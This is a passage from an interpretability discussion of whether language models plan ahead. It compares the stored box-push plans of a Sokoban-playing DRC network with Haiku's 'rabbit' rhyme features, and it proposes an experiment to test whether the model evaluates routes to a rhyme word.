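Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and by that definition a target word is only the end of a plan. The DRC stores a chain of pushes from a box to a target, but nobody has found that Haiku stores the words between the line break and "rabbit" in advance. The "rabbit" features work more like a goal that shapes the choice of each word leading up to it.

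Backward planning brings the evidence closer to Bush and colleagues' definition of planning, because a representation of the future influences what the model does now. The language experiments offer little evidence for their other condition, that the model evaluates its plans. In the "a/an" task, only one noun fits the description, so the model has no alternatives to compare.

Haiku's couplet is more suggestive of search, because "rabbit" and "habit" were active together. Lindsey and colleagues count having several candidates as one sign of planning. But the model may have chosen "rabbit" only because the first line mentions a carrot. Search would require the model to favour a word partly because a good line can lead to it, and the experiments did not test for this.

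An experimenter could test whether the model evaluates routes to a rhyme word by making one candidate hard to reach without changing the rhyme or the topic. For example, the prompt could forbid comparisons, which would rule out the route Haiku took to "rabbit". If the model evaluates routes, the "rabbit" features should weaken at the line break, before it writes any of the second line. If they stay equally strong and the model has difficulty only later, it probably chose the word without evaluating routes to it.
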